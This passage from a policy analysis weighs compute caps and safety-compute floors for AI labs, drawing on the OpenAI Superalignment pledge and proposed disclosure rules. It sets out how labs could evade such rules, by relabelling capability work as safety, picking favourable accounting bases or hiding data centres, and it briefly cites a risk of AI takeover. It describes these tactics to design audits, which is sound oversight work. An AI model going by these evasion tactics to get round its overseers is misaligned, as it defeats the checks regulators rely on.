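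Only the absolute cap removes the gain from buying more chips for capability research, so a lab's access to capital and the supply of chips no longer affect its capability compute. The cap would also stop labs from adding capability compute as AI makes their researchers more productive. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that labs have a strong incentive to buy compute in proportion to that productivity, so that they can test the additional ideas. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli puts the figure below 50 percent after accounting for the growth in compute.

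In that analysis, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubled research labour, progress would be twice as fast if the lab also doubled its compute, but only 46 percent faster if compute stayed fixed. The exponent on compute is close to the 0.5 that Gan assumes for the pace elasticity, although it comes from another model and not from a direct measurement.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each took to develop. The results suggest that compute caps alone, even absolute ones, are unlikely to slow such innovation much. But among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute needed doubled each year, so a cap that never rose would block more of them over time.

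*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on total R&D compute over taxes on tokens, bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training. If the cap included safety research, a lab would lose a unit of capability compute for every unit it gave to safety. A lab that kept safety at 6 percent of its compute under a 75-unit cap would do 4.5 units of safety work, down from 6.

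Regulators could also restrict which models do the research. Under a deployment lag, a lab may use only models that are at least some months old for its own AI research; Lifland and colleagues suggest perhaps nine. Buying more chips would let the lab run more copies of an old model, but not use a newer one. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates a cap on capability research's share as about as good as a lag, or slightly better. It ideally favors using both, since the cap slows research immediately and the lag has more effect in the long run.

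### What the share is a share of

A safety floor of 25 percent of all compute is much stricter than one of 25 percent of research compute, and the gap widens as a lab uses more of its compute to serve customers. Anthropic used about 73 percent of its compute for research in the first half of 2026, so it would have to use 34 percent of its research compute for safety. A lab that splits its compute evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, would have to use half. If safety starts at 6 percent of research compute and all the extra comes from capability research, capability compute falls by 30 percent at Anthropic and by 47 percent at the lab with the even split. If the floor is 25 percent of research compute instead, it falls by 20 percent at both.

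Counting all compute also makes it more expensive to serve customers, because a lab needs one unit of safety compute for every three units it uses for anything else. Excluding the compute used to serve customers gives labs a reason to classify research as serving customers. Dean and Larsen address one version of this problem by counting customer traffic as capability compute if the lab later trains on it.

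In the example, idle chips make up 7 percent of the total, including spares, machines that are down and new racks not yet in use. If a cap on capability research is a percentage of a total that includes idle chips, a lab can raise its limit by keeping old chips it would otherwise scrap. Under a 15 percent cap, every 100 idle units would allow another 15 units of capability research.

The result also depends on whether the floor is measured in dollars or chip-hours. If it is measured in dollars, a lab could assign its most expensive compute to safety. Suppose compute rented at short notice costs twice as much per chip-hour as compute under a long contract. A lab that spends $25 of every $100 on safety at the higher price, and the rest at the lower price, meets a 25 percent floor while giving safety only 14 percent of its chip-hours.

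Plain chip-hours have the opposite problem, because a lab could assign its oldest chips to safety. If new chips do four times as much work per hour as old ones, a quarter of the hours could be only 8 percent of the work. Dean and Larsen would convert all chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, and have labs publish the conversion ratios.

A safety floor based on the chips a lab owns would miss much of the industry. Epoch AI distinguishes between the compute developers own and the compute they use, because some developers rent most of their compute from cloud companies. Anthropic could meet such a floor with very little safety compute, while SpaceX's floor would include chips that it rents to Anthropic and can't assign to safety. Basing the floor on the compute a lab uses, whoever owns it, avoids both problems.

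It would still miss research that uses compute counted as someone else's. A lab might pay a contractor to run experiments, or buy access to a rival's model and use it to do research. Lifland wants auditors to check for this use of outside models, and Dean and Larsen list external compute among the loopholes that worry them most.

### OpenAI's 20 percent of compute "secured to date"

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than humans. It promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" made this a fixed amount, so the pledge didn't cover chips that OpenAI ordered later.

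OpenAI also gave no schedule for its promised 20 percent. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* in *Fortune*, cites a source who said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and tripled that every year. Over four years it would use 4,000 unit-years, where a unit-year is one unit running for a year. Setting aside 20 percent of the original 100 units each year would give the safety team 80 unit-years, or 2 percent of the total. Setting aside 5 percent of them each year would give it 20 unit-years, or 0.5 percent. A floor of 20 percent of the compute in use would give it 800 unit-years. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the promise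 would have had little effect on capability research by the fourth year.

Kahn reports that OpenAI didn't keep its pledge. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team received its compute through the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more between reviews. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

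The sources were anonymous, but their account fits what Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote publicly when he resigned. He said the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had already replied to Leike that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They put more emphasis on testing models under development, but Kahn's account of their reply includes no figure for compute.

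A company could break a share floor as easily as OpenAI broke its pledge if outsiders couldn't see the numbers. But with a clearly defined base and regular reports, OpenAI's shortfall would have shown up in the first quarter.

### A 15 percent cap on capability research

Lifland had suggested audited compute reports, and Dean and Larsen's proposal of November 2026 adds a cap on the share of compute that goes to capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at a rapidly increasing speed, by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to put more durable rules in place.

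In their illustration, capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of total compute. Most of those 46 points go to customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 percent. Research without significant effects on capability gets only 7 points, rising from 4 to 11 percent, and the classifiers that screen for misuse get another 7.

Because the cap is a percentage, a lab that buys more chips is allowed to do more capability research. In their instructions for logging, classifying and disclosing compute, Dean and Larsen don't discuss whether labs would increase their total compute for this reason. The incentive could be strong. Each unit of capability compute would need 5.7 units of other compute beside it, so serving more customers would raise a lab's limit, and the lab might sell them access to its models at cost for that reason.

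A lab that started with 66 units of capability compute out of 100 would need 440 units in total to keep all 66 under the cap. No lab could get that many at once, but one whose compute doubles every six months would reach 440 units in about 13 months through planned growth. The cap would therefore set its capability compute back by about 13 months.

This 13-month lag is close to Dean and Larsen's estimate of one year. For an 18-month takeoff period, Gan's equation gives a delay of about nine months if the pace elasticity is 0.5 and about twelve months if it is 1. Dean and Larsen's estimate therefore seems plausible if labs' total compute grows as planned. If the cap led labs to hold 25 percent more compute than planned, the lag would shrink by about two months. If it led them to hold twice as much as planned, it would shrink by six.

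Such a large response is unlikely in 2027 because the labs couldn't get the chips, but it becomes more likely the longer the cap lasts. An absolute cap set at 15 percent of a lab's January 2027 compute would cut capability research by the same amount on the first day, and the lab couldn't weaken the cap by buying more chips.

### Relabelling capability work as safety work

A lab can also meet a floor by relabeling capability compute as safety research. Suppose it uses 94 units of compute for capabilities and 6 for safety, then reclassifies 19 of the capability units as safety. Its safety share rises from 6 to 25 percent, and its models improve as fast as before. An outsider who sees only the share and the new models would conclude that the lab had added safety research without cutting capability work.

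Much research serves both safety and capability, so a false label can be hard to spot. Gan notes that a cloud company can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder.

Westover and Sheffield want a definition of "capabilities activities" that withstands relabelling and lets reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify a project. The simplest definition that meets both criteria would count everything an AI company does as capability work. They prefer to exclude narrow safety work and narrow product development, so that labs can use the remaining compute to improve safety and give outsiders access to their models. They would consider dropping these exclusions if they proved too hard to judge. They don't worry much about activities that use little compute.

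The definition of "capabilities activities" suits a cap better than a floor. A cap only requires someone to decide whether a project is capability research, but a floor also requires them to decide whether it is safety research, and narrow product development is neither. If a regulator counted everything outside "capabilities activities" towards the floor, a lab could comply by improving its products. If the regulator used the simplest definition instead, no lab could comply, because nothing would count as safety research.

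Dean and Larsen's disclosures would describe perhaps 30 projects that a lab classifies as non-capability research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of that compute were going to capability research, the sample would include at least one such project 96 percent of the time, though a reader would still have to recognise it from the description. A floor that counts only published work, like the AI Futures Project's, gives labs less reason to relabel capability research.

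### What disclosures must show

Anthropic estimated that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. If that share rose to 25 percent under a floor, the increase wouldn't show whether Anthropic had bought more compute or cut capability research. The table shows what labs could report six months after a floor took effect, if each would otherwise have had a research budget of 200 units.

| | Safety share reported | Research budget | Capability compute reported | Actual capability compute |
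|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 6% | 200 | 188 | 188 |
| Displacement | 25% | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Full absorption | 25% | 250.7 | 188 | 188 |
| Relabelling, planned budget | 25% | 200 | 150 | 188 |
| Relabelling, larger budget | 25% | 250.7 | 188 | 238.7 |

The four labs under the floor report the same share. Absolute amounts distinguish the lab that displaced capability research from the one that absorbed the floor, but readers can't use them to detect relabelling. In the last row, the lab buys 50.7 extra units of compute for capability research and labels them safety. Its report looks the same as one from a lab that fully absorbed the floor, but its capability compute is 27 percent higher than it would have been without the floor.

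A useful disclosure would therefore give each category's compute in a common unit, as well as its share. It has to include customer compute, because a lab can report a larger research budget without buying anything if it moves chips from customers to safety. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks. Such frequent reports would show whether a lab had moved compute into safety just before a yearly count, but the figures would also fluctuate as large training runs started and finished.

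Lifland argues that auditors must verify how much compute a company has as well as how it uses it, since otherwise the company can do prohibited work on chips they never see. If the displacing lab in the table had another 38 units in an unreported data centre, it would have lost no capability compute.

Even good audits would leave some doubt. Dean and Larsen argue that a determined company could defeat their basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a lab that reported 15 percent for capability research might be using 21 percent. They would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later move them to a channel with real penalties for false statements, such as financial reports. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several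 organisations about as much access as its internal risk assessors have. It says the evaluators would monitor metrics including how it divides its compute.

The hardest number to establish is how much compute the lab would have had without the floor. If a lab's research budget grows from 100 to 250 units in six months, an observer can recognize this as absorption only by knowing that the lab had planned for 200. Labs order compute a year or more ahead, so contracts signed before anyone proposed the floor would show most of that plan. A regulator could collect these contracts, along with several quarters of compute reports, before announcing the rule. If it waited until afterwards, labs might already have ordered extra chips in anticipation of the floor, and those chips would look like part of their original plans.
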